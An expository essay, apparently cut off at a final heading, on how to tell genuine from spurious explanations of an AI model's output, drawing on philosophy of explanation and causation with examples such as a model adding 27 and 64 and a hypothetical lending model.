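# Genuine and Spurious Explanations of an AI System's Output

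## Why-questions, causes and what is inside a neural network

An explanation of an AI system's output answers the question why the system produced it. A genuine explanation cites what actually produced the output. A spurious one fits the output, or passes some test, without citing what produced it. Telling them apart is hard even in very small cases. Take a language model, which is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Someone types "27 + 64 =" and the model answers 91. Here are three explanations:

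1. The model carries the one. It adds 7 and 4 to get 11, keeps the final 1, takes the other 1 over to the tens, and there adds 2, 6 and 1 to get 9.
2. The model estimates. One part of it puts the sum somewhere between 87 and 95, another part works out separately that the last digit is 1, and only 91 satisfies both.
3. The model remembers. The sum turned up in the text it learned from, and it stored the answer.

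All three lead to 91, but at most one can be a true and complete account of the computation, and the answer alone is not enough to tell which, if any.

Asking for more sums helps less than one might think, because there are only 8,100 ways to pair one two-digit number with another, and a large model could store them all. The same problem arose in *Learning to Execute* (2014), an early paper on training a network to predict what short computer programs would print. A network can add column by column, ignore carrying, and still be right whenever no carry comes up. Or it can memorise every two-digit sum and break longer sums into two-digit pieces. *Learning to Execute* states, "We do not know how heavily our model relies on memorization," and leaves the obvious test, using examples very unlike the training data, for later. Researchers can now also look inside a model. *On the Biology of a Large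 Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports something like the estimating account in one model from the AI company Anthropic, but this does not establish how other models add.

### What the question asks for

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of what AI designers can learn from philosophy and psychology, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Such a question presupposes its explanandum, so "Why did the model answer 91?" presupposes that the model answered 91. The explanandum here is also narrow, because it is one answer on one occasion. "Why is this model good at addition?" is a different question and could have a messier answer, since the model might recall the answer to 2 + 2 but carry digits in longer sums.

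Most why-questions also have an unstated second half, the alternative that did not happen, which is called the foil. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that this was where the money was. Besch and Gerstenberg point out in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’* that Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, while the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone. Changing the foil changes the right answer, even though the facts stay the same. The philosopher Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, uses the example of a famine in India. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the government's failure to store food explains why it struck India rather than other countries. Both explanations can be genuine, because two explanations are rivals only if they answer the same question.

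The three accounts of 91 are rivals in this strict sense because they give conflicting explanations of the same contrasts. A schoolteacher would have 81 in mind as the foil, since that is the answer someone gets by forgetting to carry. Someone who slips in the last column might get 92.

| | Why 91 and not 81? | Why 91 and not 92? |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying | A one moved over to the tens | 7 and 4 leave a 1 in the units |
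| Estimating | 81 lies outside the estimate | The separate last digit is 1 |
| Remembering | The stored answer is 91 | The stored answer is 91 |

The recall account gives the same reply to every contrast. That makes it dull, but dullness is no evidence against it.

On Lipton's view, an answer to such a question must cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a late complication of the disease, but only if Jones had no syphilis. Lipton admits that the rule is too simple. It works best when there are two actual cases to compare, and often there is only one, such as a thermometer whose mercury rose rather than fell, or a model that answered 91.

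People are fairly good at guessing the unspoken foil of a why-question. Besch and Gerstenberg gave 200 people 15 short scenes and asked some of them what a questioner meant by a bare "why". Their choices correlated strongly (0.82) with what other participants, who knew the outcome, thought could have happened instead, and less strongly (0.58) with what others had expected beforehand. Four language models gave inconsistent results on the same test. So when someone asks a model "why 91?", it may well answer a different question from the one they had in mind.

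"Why did it say that?" is also ambiguous in a way that choosing a foil does not resolve. The question can be about process (what inside the model produced 91), training (how the model came to have that process), or justification (what makes 91 a good answer).

Biologists have long separated the process question from the training question. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen distinguished the mechanism that causes an animal's behaviour from the way that behaviour develops during its life. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies this distinction to AI, where development includes the training data and the design of the network. For the sum, a developmental answer might be that the training text contained a lot of correct arithmetic and that training made correct continuations more likely. That is probably true, but it is compatible with the network carrying digits, estimating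 the answer or remembering it.

A justification is even less informative about process. The fact that 27 plus 64 is 91 justifies the answer 91 whether it comes from the model or a pocket calculator. Miller defines a justification as showing why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how the system made it. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian. Calling the stop "lawfully correct and safe" justifies it but doesn't describe how the car turned the camera's input into braking.

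A person's reason for doing something can differ from the reasons that justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) imagines a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it, one that counts in its favour. But the Chancellor wants to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, and that is her motivating reason, the one she acts on. A press release about child obesity would describe a real benefit of the tax but mislead readers about why she introduced it.

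It is also unclear whether AI systems have motivating reasons at all. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) asks whether theories of explainable AI should be modelled on human motivating reasons, given that AI systems presumably lack mental states. Researchers can pursue the process question without settling this. For example, someone can find the wheel that carries the one in a mechanical adding machine without assuming that the machine has beliefs.

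### What is in the network

A neural network is a calculation with many steps. The input to a language model is text, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens, and the first step turns each token into a list of numbers. The numbers then pass through a series of layers. A typical unit in a layer, called a neuron, takes numbers from earlier in the calculation, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing any negative total with zero. If the incoming numbers are 2 and 3 and the weights are 0.5 and 1, the neuron produces 4. If the second weight is −1 instead, the total is −2 and the neuron produces 0.

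The number a neuron outputs is its activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, but the model computes new activations each time, so "27 + 64 =" produces a different set from "27 + 65 =". In the language models that Lindsey and colleagues studied, layers of neurons that work on each token separately alternate with attention layers, which move information between tokens. Information must move between tokens here because the answer comes after the equals sign and depends on both numbers before it. The last step gives every possible next token a score, and in this case 91 gets the highest.

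A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Concepts often correspond to directions in this space rather than to single neurons. The blog post *The Story So Far* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 active together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. As vectors, these are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Neuron 1 alone cannot distinguish a cat from a chair because it is active for both. Measuring how far the activations point along (1, 1, 0) would give a better chance of telling them apart.

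Models also represent information in shapes other than straight lines. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a model that places each number on several circles at once, one each for the remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. The number 27, for example, sits at 1, 2, 7 and 27 on these circles. Single neurons can also be useful units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the units that researchers extract with special tools.

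Anyone who has the weights can run the model on "27 + 64 =" and print every activation. People still have good reason to call networks black boxes. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) observes that one could in principle write out a language model as one enormous mathematical function, but that this alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular case.

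Lipton imagines that a car is belching black smoke and God gives its owner a complete deduction of the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the car. This may not help much, because most of the causes it lists are also causes of the car's running normally, and the owner wants to know what made the difference. A printout of the network has the same defect. The output 91 can be deduced from it, but the numbers that make the output 91 rather than 81 are mixed in with a great many that would be there either way, and none of them is labelled "carry".

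Nobody wrote such labels. According to Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, language models learn their own strategies during training, and these arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares understanding them to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, which contains every instruction but none of the names or comments.

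### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can change the numbers inside a network as well as read them. Lipton remarks that the experiment we would really like to perform would compare Smith as he is with Smith as he would have been without paresis. Nobody can do that with Smith, but researchers can come close with a network by running the same weights on the same input with a single internal value altered. Setting a value from outside and letting everything that depends on it change accordingly is called an intervention.

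The bluntest intervention is ablation, which removes or blanks out part of the network, for instance by setting its activations to zero. If the model carries, ablating only the part that carries should change the answer from 91 to 81. If it estimates, ablating the part that finds the last digit should leave the answer close to 91 but often with the wrong last digit.

Patching, also called interchange intervention, is more delicate. It replaces a value with the one that the network computes on a different input. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) sets out the usual procedure. For the sum, a researcher would run the model on 27 + 64 and on 20 + 61, saving the activations each time. They would then run 27 + 64 again, replace the activation at one chosen place with the one from 20 + 61, and let the later layers carry on from there.

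The second sum, 20 + 61, has the same tens digits as 27 + 64 and its answer has the same last digit, but it involves no carry. If the patched model answers 81, the chosen place holds something that the tens digit of the answer depends on. That could be a carry or a rough estimate of the sum, since the estimate for 20 + 61 is lower as well. A second patch, from 17 + 14, would help to separate the two, because that sum also has a carry but comes to only 31. The patch should leave the answer at 91 if the place holds only the carry, and pull it down towards 31 if the place holds the estimate.

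Lindsey and colleagues tried both kinds of intervention on a model that was completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered Austin, and they suspected that it first arrived at Texas and then at the capital of Texas. When they suppressed the internal units that stood for Dallas, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the units that prompt it to say a capital, it produced words that were not capitals. (They pushed the units to negative values, which is a stronger intervention than blanking them out.) When they suppressed the units for Texas and switched on those for California, which they had found by running a sentence about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. They also found that the model used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. A model may therefore use two routes at once, and the true account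 of its answer to 27 + 64 might be a mixture.

### Kinds of explanation on offer

People offer explanations of a model's output in several forms:

- Scores for input features rate how much each part of the input contributed to the output, and LIME and SHAP, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) lists among the standard methods, both produce them.
- A stand-in model is a simpler model that imitates the complicated one, in the hope that what is true of the imitation is true of the original.
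- The system's own account is whatever the model writes when someone asks how it got 91, for example that it carried the one.
- A probe is a small model that learns to read some property of the input from a network's activations, as in *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), where one experiment used probes to detect whether a three-digit addition involved a carry.
- A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that, according to whoever proposes it, produces the behaviour.

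Real studies mix these. To study the Dallas sentence, Lindsey and colleagues built a stand-in for the model, with 30 million units that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced a circuit-like diagram through it. Because the stand-in does not reproduce the model exactly, they treated each diagram as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening on the original model. They estimate that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

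## Possible, plausible and actual explanations

Carrying, estimating and remembering would each explain why a model answers 91 to 27 + 64, if the model worked that way. Philosophers call such an account a potential explanation. The term goes back to Carl Hempel, who in the mid-twentieth century treated an explanation as an argument from laws and particular facts to the thing being explained. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, Hempel counted an argument with the right structure as a potential explanation even if its premises were false. Lipton uses the term for anything that meets all the conditions on an explanation except, perhaps, truth. An actual explanation must also be true. A potential explanation can be very implausible, as alien abduction is when a neighbour goes missing.

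An actual explanation has to be true of the particular output it explains. A model could have the answer to 27 + 64 stored in its weights and still arrive at 91 by estimating on a given occasion. It would then be false to say that the model answered from memory on that occasion.

Philosophers who study mechanisms similarly distinguish how-possibly accounts, which describe parts and steps that would produce a behaviour, from how-actually accounts, which describe the ones that do. Building a small network that adds by carrying shows that networks can carry, but not that any particular language model does. Woodward (2025), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, gives the example of a researcher who finds that aspirin relieves headaches. The claim "aspirin relieves headaches by mechanism M" would tell us more, if true, than "aspirin relieves headaches". But the researcher's findings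 are no evidence for M, because they fit any other mechanism equally well.

### Lovely explanations and likely ones

Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, calls the explanation that is most probably correct the likeliest, and the one that would give the most understanding if it were correct the loveliest. The likeliest explanation is not always the loveliest. Someone who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is almost certainly right, but a dormative power is just a power to put people to sleep. "The model answered 91 because it has learned to add" is likely and unlovely in the same way. The explanation that the model adds digit by digit and carries is much lovelier, since it would explain the answers to thousands of other sums with a procedure that most people learned at school. Lipton lists scope, precision, mechanism, unification and simplicity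 among the features that make an explanation lovely, though he admits that nobody has an uncontroversial analysis of the last two.

Lipton thinks that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. They ask which hypothesis would best explain the evidence and conclude that it is probably true. This is called inference to the best explanation, and Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, writes it out as two premises and a conclusion. For the sum, it might go like this:

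1. The model answers 91 to 27 + 64, and gets other sums right too.
2. Of the competing explanations that anyone has proposed, carrying would explain this best.
3. So the model carries.

Lipton adds that the best explanation has to be good enough, since scientists sometimes reject every available explanation. The explanations also have to compete. Opium's dormative power and the action of its molecules on the brain don't compete, because someone can accept both. "Best" has to mean loveliest rather than likeliest, because "scientists infer the likeliest explanation" is about as informative as "great chefs prepare the tastiest meals".

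His main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who investigated childbed fever in a nineteenth-century hospital. Almost all the women who caught it were in one of the two maternity wards, so Semmelweis could discard explanations that applied equally to both, such as something affecting the whole district. He knew that medical students examined women only in that ward and came there straight from autopsies. Infection from the students would explain the difference between the wards. He then made the students disinfect their hands, and the fever subsided. Semmelweis now had both a hypothesis that explained the facts well and the result of an experiment, and it matters a great deal which of the two entitled him to believe the hypothesis.

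### When every candidate is false

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that the best available explanation may only be the best of a bad lot. Dellsén illustrates this with a version of one of van Fraassen's own examples. Someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and their cheese disappears. They don't consider that they might have a mouse, and think of only three explanations: an elaborate prank, hallucinations combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of these, so they conclude that it was a prank.

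In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, Ladyman, Douven, Horsten and van Fraassen (1997) point out that the inference lacks a premise it needs, that no explanation people have failed to think of is as good as the best one they have. This is hard to believe about trained networks. A sensible person who had never looked inside a language model might well list only carrying and remembering. If they were asking about the model in which Lindsey and colleagues found something like estimating, they would be choosing between two false explanations.

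In *Is the Best Good Enough?*, Lipton (1993) tries to show that the objection undermines itself. The objection is that scientists can reliably rank the theories they have thought of by probability, but have no reason to think the truth is among them. On this view, they are like someone who knows that Jones is the fastest miler in Britain and wants to know whether he will win the Olympics.

Lipton replies that scientists can always compare a theory with its own denial. Either the model carries or it doesn't, so one of the two must be true, and a reliable ranker will rank the true one first. Dellsén answers that a denial usually explains nothing. If someone comes home to a broken lock and overturned furniture, a break-in would explain both, but "there was no break-in" explains neither. A rule of choosing the better explanation would therefore automatically favor the break-in, and it would favor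 any other explanation over its denial in the same way, however silly the explanation was.

Lipton also has a cleverer reply. Scientists rank new theories with the help of old ones, which they use to understand their instruments and interpret their data. If the old theories were badly wrong, the rankings would be unreliable, so anyone who accepts that the rankings are reliable must also accept that the old theories are roughly true. But scientists arrived at the old theories in the same way, by thinking of candidates and picking the best, so their candidates must have included roughly true theories.

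Dellsén argues that this reply depends on an ambiguity in the word "reliable". A reliable ranker could mean someone who follows the evidence. Scientists may well do that, but evidence can mislead, so their old theories could still be false. Geologists once had good evidence against Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, and the evidence came to favour it only in the 1950s or 1960s. A reliable ranker could also mean someone who ranks theories by how close they are to the truth. That would require roughly true background theories, but nobody who takes the bad lot objection seriously would grant that scientists are reliable in this sense.

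Dellsén seems to have the stronger argument. Even if Lipton were right, his conclusion would be about science in general. He accepts that in particular cases scientists fail to find even an approximately correct explanation, and one answer from one network is a particular case. Researchers who study trained networks also have few settled theories to help them rank new theories.

Other philosophers would revise the inference rather than defend it as it stands. In *There Are No Bad Lots*, Davey (2024) allows it only when people have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which means using it fairly late in an inquiry. The person with the missing cheese would have to consider other explanations before drawing a conclusion.

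### Ruling out the rivals

Woodward thinks the whole approach is mistaken. He sees no reason to believe a hypothesis just because it would explain something well if it were true. He compares this with prediction. Being able to predict diabetes or schizophrenia from just a few genes would be very useful, but that is no evidence that anyone can.

He makes the same point about simplicity. Suppose X and Y are correlated, and Y cannot be causing X. Either X causes Y, or some third thing, Z, causes both. The first explanation is simpler because it involves one causal connection instead of two, but good scientists wouldn't accept it for that reason. They would look for Z, or run a randomised experiment. If they found Z, it would be odd to call the true explanation worse than the false one because it was less simple.

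The philosophers William Roche and Elliott Sober have a formal version of this claim, which Woodward (2024), in a longer draft of *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, endorses in spirit. Let O be an observation, H a hypothesis, and EXPL the proposition that H would explain O if both were true. Then:

Pr(H | O and EXPL) = Pr(H | O)

The left side is the probability of H given both O and EXPL, and the right side is its probability given O alone. If they are equal, someone who already knows O should not become more confident in H on learning that H would explain O.

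What should make people more confident, according to Woodward, is evidence that rules out the alternatives. He calls this inference to the only explanation, and takes its structure from the philosopher Alexander Bird. Applied to the sum, it looks like this:

1. There is some explanation of why the model answered 91.
2. Carrying, estimating and remembering are the only potential explanations.
3. The evidence rules out carrying and remembering.
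4. So the model estimated.

The evidence in step 3 has to be independent of how well each account would explain the answer. Patching in values from other sums, such as 20 + 61 and 17 + 14, could help provide this evidence. Loveliness still helps researchers decide which hypotheses are worth testing. Woodward reads some famous cases this way. Darwin argued that functionless traits refute divine creation, so he was rejecting the main rival as false rather than as unlovely, although he also wrote that a false theory could hardly explain so many facts so well, which sounds like inference to the best explanation. One can read Semmelweis's case similarly. The infection hypothesis was worth testing because it would explain so much, but the main reason to believe it was what happened when the students disinfected their hands.

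The weak point is step 2, where the bad lot problem returns. Woodward concedes that alternatives nobody has considered undermine the support for a theory, but he thinks that researchers can often search for them systematically. Physicists can describe a whole range of rivals to general relativity using a few measurable parameters and principles. When experiments confirm one of those principles, they eliminate every theory that violates it. A properly randomised experiment likewise makes every common-cause explanation very unlikely, including those nobody has thought of. Lyons (2006), reviewing Lipton's book on the subject, suggests on the sceptic's behalf that if a theory has no rivals, the best explanation may be that scientists haven't tried hard to find any.

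Nobody has a list, like the physicists', of all the ways a network might add. But interventions can settle narrower questions without one, such as whether changing the value at a certain place in the network changes the tens digit of the answer. Lipton's idea of comparing a claim with its denial ran into trouble because denials make poor explanations. Experiments avoid this problem because a result can count against a claim without explaining anything.

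### Faithful and plausible

AI researchers usually discuss these issues in terms of faithfulness and plausibility. The standard reference is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which urges researchers in natural language processing to distinguish more clearly between the standards an explanation might meet. An explanation is plausible if it convinces the person who receives it, and faithful if it accurately describes how the system reached its output. A genuine explanation has to be faithful, but it may not convince anyone.

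Suppose a model really does get 91 by estimating the sum and working out the last digit separately. A schoolteacher and a market trader both want to know how it got the answer. The trader does sums in much the same way, while the teacher thinks that no one can get an exact answer from an estimate.

| Explanation | Listener | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It estimated, and found the last digit separately | Trader | Yes | Yes |
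| It carried the one | Teacher | Yes | No |
| It estimated, and found the last digit separately | Teacher | No | Yes |
| It always answers with a prime number | Either | No | No |

(91 is 7 times 13.) The estimating explanation appears in the table twice because plausibility depends on the listener, whereas faithfulness depends only on the explanation and the model.

Now suppose a company asks a thousand teachers to rate these explanations, and they rate carrying far above the others. The teachers have seen the sum, the answer and the explanations, but nothing of what went on inside the model. They would have given the same ratings whether the model had carried the one or memorised the answer, so the ratings cannot measure what happened inside it, and asking more teachers wouldn't help. The ratings would be evidence of faithfulness if the raters knew about the process independently, for example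 because they had done the patching experiments themselves, but then it would be better to look at the experiments. The same applies when the model itself wrote the explanation, however fluent it is.

Ratings are still a reasonable way to find out whether people understand and accept an explanation, but it is risky for developers to use them to choose between explanations of how a model works. In this case, developers would wrongly choose carrying.

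Checking an explanation against the model's outputs isn't enough to confirm it, because different procedures can give the same answers. A short program that carries digits, a pocket calculator and a printed table could all agree with the model on every two-digit sum. So even a stand-in model that matches the original's answers perfectly may work differently.

Disagreement is more informative. If the program answers 91 and the model answers 81, the program is not a correct account of what the model did with that sum. The correct account may still be hard to identify, because 81 could come from a forgotten carry or an estimate that was ten too low.

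Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that it may be unrealistic to treat faithfulness as all or nothing, and that it would be more useful to talk about degrees. For example, "The model went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin" describes something that really happened in the model but leaves out the shortcut that ran alongside it, so it is better to call this explanation partly faithful than simply faithful or unfaithful. Woodward makes a similar allowance for scientific theories. Newton's theory of gravity is less accurate than general relativity, but it can still explain the motion of the planets because it is approximately right about what depends on what within its domain.

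### No answer key

People usually check an answer by comparing it with the truth. A teacher can mark 91 right or wrong with an answer key, but there is no key for how a trained network arrived at 91. To make one from the weights, researchers would have to work out what procedure the network follows, which is what they wanted the explanation for.

An explanation that matches human reasons is plausible, but it may not be faithful to the model. For example, researchers can ask people to mark the words that made them think a film review was favourable, then score an explanation of a model's verdict by how well it matches those words. The model may have relied on quite different words, so a high score shows only that the explanation resembles the reasons a person would give.

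It is better to test explanation methods on a network whose mechanism is known because somebody built it in. An engineer could set the weights of a small network by hand so that it adds by carrying, with one neuron active whenever there is a one to carry. If a method describes this network as estimating the sum, or picks out the wrong neuron as the one that carries, we know the method is wrong. Training a network on sums that somebody worked out by carrying would not be enough, because the network might learn another way to get the same answers.

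Built-in mechanisms are more useful for identifying bad methods than for confirming good ones. A hand-built network can be small and tidy, with a single neuron for the carry. A trained model may spread the same information over many neurons and use several routes at once, so a method could pass every test on tidy networks and still fail on the models people use. Engineers can also build in only the mechanisms they have thought of, which is a version of the bad lot problem. Someone who had never imagined a network placing numbers on circles, like the one Goodfire described, would not have built a test network that worked that way, and would not know how well their method could handle one.

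## What makes a cited factor a real cause

When a model is asked for 27 + 64 and answers 91, many of its neurons are active, and an explanation could cite any of them. Since the 1940s, philosophers of science have tried to define what makes a factor present at an outcome one of its causes, and they have learned most from bad explanations that satisfied their own definitions.

### Deriving the outcome

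Hempel thought that explaining an outcome meant deriving it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, he required true premises from which the outcome follows logically. At least one premise had to be a law of nature, and the derivation had to fail without that law. For example, an astronomer can derive where Mars will be next year from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and Mars's present position and velocity. Hempel thought we understand an outcome when we see that we could have expected it. He hoped to define explanation without relying on the notion of a cause, which he thought needed explaining just as much.

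One kind of counterexample to Hempel's account of explanation reverses a good explanation. Suppose a flagpole is 10 metres tall and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Since light travels in straight lines, the shadow must be 10 metres long, and this seems a good explanation of the shadow's length. But we can just as easily derive the pole's height from the shadow. That second argument meets all of Hempel's conditions, yet nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres tall because of its shadow. The same problem arises with addition. Given the answer 91 and the first number, 27, anyone can work out that the second number was 64, but the answer is not why someone typed 64.

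The other counterexample comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant. John Jones is a man who regularly takes them. So John Jones does not become pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills are not why he doesn't become pregnant. A defender of Hempel could say that the first premise isn't a law, but they would then need an account of laws that excludes it, and no account has won general acceptance.

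Salmon's remedy was to require that a factor make a difference to the probability of the outcome. Within a group A, a factor C is relevant to an outcome B only if:

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

Among men, the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills, so the pills are irrelevant. Among women, the pills lower the probability, so they are relevant. This comparison gives the right answer about Jones, but a factor can be relevant to the probability of an outcome without causing it. A storm is more probable when a barometer reading is low, but the reading doesn't cause the storm, because low air pressure causes both.

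### Changing the factor

One can test whether barometers cause storms by pushing the needle down by hand and seeing whether a storm follows. Woodward builds on this idea in his account of causation, where X is causally relevant to Y if some intervention on X, with suitable other variables held fixed, changes Y or its probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions that a change to X must meet to count as an intervention. They are easiest to follow in the example of a drug trial, where X is whether a patient takes the drug and Y is whether the patient recovers.

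1. The intervention alone settles X. Patients in the trial don't decide for themselves whether to take the drug.
2. It doesn't affect Y by a route that bypasses X. If the attention of a doctor makes patients feel better, the trial breaks this condition.
3. Nothing that brings about the intervention also affects Y by another route. A doctor who picks out the healthiest patients for the drug breaks this one.
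4. It leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that lie between X and Y.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to a value rather than observing that it has that value. For the barometer, P(storm | needle low) is higher than P(storm), but P(storm | do(needle low)) equals P(storm). Interventions also show that the flagpole's height affects its shadow and not the reverse, since a taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but removing the shadow with a floodlight would not change the pole.

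The clause about holding other variables fixed is there because effects can cancel. Suppose one unit in a network adds 6 to a score and also switches on a second unit, which subtracts 6. Turning the first unit on or off never changes the score. But if a researcher holds the second unit fixed, turning on the first raises the score by 6. The first unit is therefore a direct cause of the score, even though its total effect is zero.

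The account uses causal notions to define an intervention. Critics are right that this makes it circular, so it cannot reduce causation to something else. But people can still learn whether a drug works by running a trial, even though they need to know other causal facts first, such as how the patients came to take the drug.

On Woodward's view, a good explanation also lets people answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". Coulomb's law, together with the shape of a charged wire and the charge along it, explains the strength of the electric field nearby. A physicist can also use the law to work out what the field would have been if the wire had been a loop. The colour of the wire is not part of the explanation because painting the wire would not change the field. An explanation is deeper if it lets people answer more of these questions. Galileo's law gives the speed of a falling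 body near the ground, but with Newton's we can also work out how fast the body would fall if the Earth were heavier.

### The lender and the district

A hypothetical lender uses a model that refuses everyone who lives in district A and nobody who lives in district B. Each district has 500 applicants, and 95% of those in A have low incomes, compared with 5% in B. Someone who has seen the decisions but not the model proposes that it refuses people because their incomes are low.

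| | Applicants | Model's decision | Decision if income were the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| District A, low income | 475 | Refuse | Refuse |
| District A, higher income | 25 | Refuse | Approve |
| District B, low income | 25 | Approve | Refuse |
| District B, higher income | 475 | Approve | Approve |

The proposal is false, although it matches 950 of the 1,000 decisions and would probably seem reasonable to most people, since lenders do care about income. If the lender raised the income on all 475 low-income forms from A and reran them with the same addresses, the model would still refuse all 475. Changing only the addresses would reverse all 1,000 decisions.

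Low income even passes a simple version of Salmon's test, because the model refuses 95% of low-income applicants and only 50% of applicants overall. Salmon's full account requires dividing people into groups until no further factor makes a difference. This rules income out, because it makes no difference once people are divided by district. But the method works only if someone thinks to check district and a few applicants have incomes unusual for their district. If everybody in A had a low income and nobody in B did, the two explanations would fit any number of past decisions equally well. Changing only the income or only the district on one form, then running the model again, could still show which explanation is right.

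Holding the address fixed matters because a person who got a large raise might move to district B, apply again and get the loan. The raise would then have helped only by way of the new address. Income could also help explain how training led the model to work this way. Perhaps people in A had often failed to repay earlier loans because they earned little, and the model learned to base its decisions on the district. The model still would not use income when it processes a form. An applicant who believed the false explanation might spend a year finding a better-paid job, apply from the same address, and be refused again.

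### When either cause would have been enough

The real cause is easy to identify in the lender's model because changing it changes the decision. This is harder in cases philosophers call overdetermination. If a unit fires when either of two inputs is on, and both are on, switching off just one changes nothing because the other is enough. Lawyers' "but-for" test counts a factor as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. By that test, neither input caused the unit to fire, which can't be right, because nothing else caused it to fire.

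Woodward's test does find that each input is relevant to the unit in general, because the first input makes all the difference when the second is off. But the second was not off. Whether the first input caused this particular firing is a question about actual causation, and the most influential attempt to define that comes from Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*. Roughly, X's having a certain value is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

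1. X really had that value, and the outcome really happened.
2. There is some way of setting other variables, possibly contrary to fact, such that changing X would then have prevented the outcome. With X left alone, the outcome must still happen under that setting. It must also happen if someone applies only part of the setting, or puts any of the remaining variables back to their actual values.
3. X contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, lighting a match and sneezing would together count as the cause of a forest fire.

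If the second input were off, the unit would fire with the first input on and stop firing with it off, so the first input is a cause. By the same reasoning, the second is also a cause.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) makes the definition stricter and simpler by letting us hold other variables only at their actual values. The second input was on, so it has to stay on or change along with the first. The cause is then the pair of inputs, and each input is only part of it. This version has the advantage of distinguishing the unit from one that needs both inputs.

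| | But-for test | Halpern and Pearl | Halpern's revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either input is enough | Neither is a cause | Each is a cause | The pair is the cause |
| The unit needs both | Each is a cause | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |

The difference between the rows matters more to someone giving an explanation than the choice of column. Halpern and Pearl remark that when either of two matches would have burned the forest down, citing one is a reasonable explanation of the fire. When both were needed, citing only one invites another question.

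Pre-emption is a related case, in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, a moment before Billy's would have. Suzy's throw is the cause even though the bottle would have shattered without it. To get this result, Halpern holds fixed the actual fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we keep that fact and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. No actual fact we could hold fixed would make the shattering depend on Billy's throw in this way.

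Some neural networks have backup parts that take over when the main part fails, so removing the main part alone may leave the output almost unchanged. To measure the main part's effect, researchers must hold the backup at its usual low activity while they remove the main part. Geneticists do much the same when a second gene takes over whenever they inactivate the first. They keep the second gene inactive and then vary the first.

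Disabling a backup to expose a redundant cause only works if researchers know where the backup is. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that removing parts one at a time will systematically miss redundant causes, and that testing every combination is impractical. Just 100 parts make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Mueller suggests also switching parts on when they would normally be off. If either of two inputs is enough to make a unit fire, switching one on while both are off would reveal its role. He adds that causes in networks often add up rather than duplicate each other exactly, in which case removing one would have at least a small effect.

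Mueller also warns that a cause of a cause is not always a cause of the final effect. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking caused the survival, but the boulder did not cause the survival. Similarly, one part of a network may affect a second, and the second may affect the output, without the first making any difference to the output. It is therefore safest to read an arrow in a circuit diagram as a claim about only the two parts it joins.

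There is no agreed definition of actual causation. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts Halpern's revision but lists several newer rivals. In one of these, Beckers's definition, a cause is a necessary member of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. Each input to the unit would then be a cause again. Halpern knows of "no way to argue convincingly" that any definition is the right one, and hopes only to show that his is useful.

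The verdicts also depend on which variables a description includes. If a description of the bottle example mentions the throws but not the hits, Suzy's and Billy's throws play identical roles, and both throws are causes under Halpern and Pearl's definition. Halpern and Pearl regard this as a strength, because it turns a dispute about causes into a dispute about which description of the world is better. But two researchers could run the same experiments on a network, describe its parts differently, and disagree about what caused the output.

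### Red or scarlet

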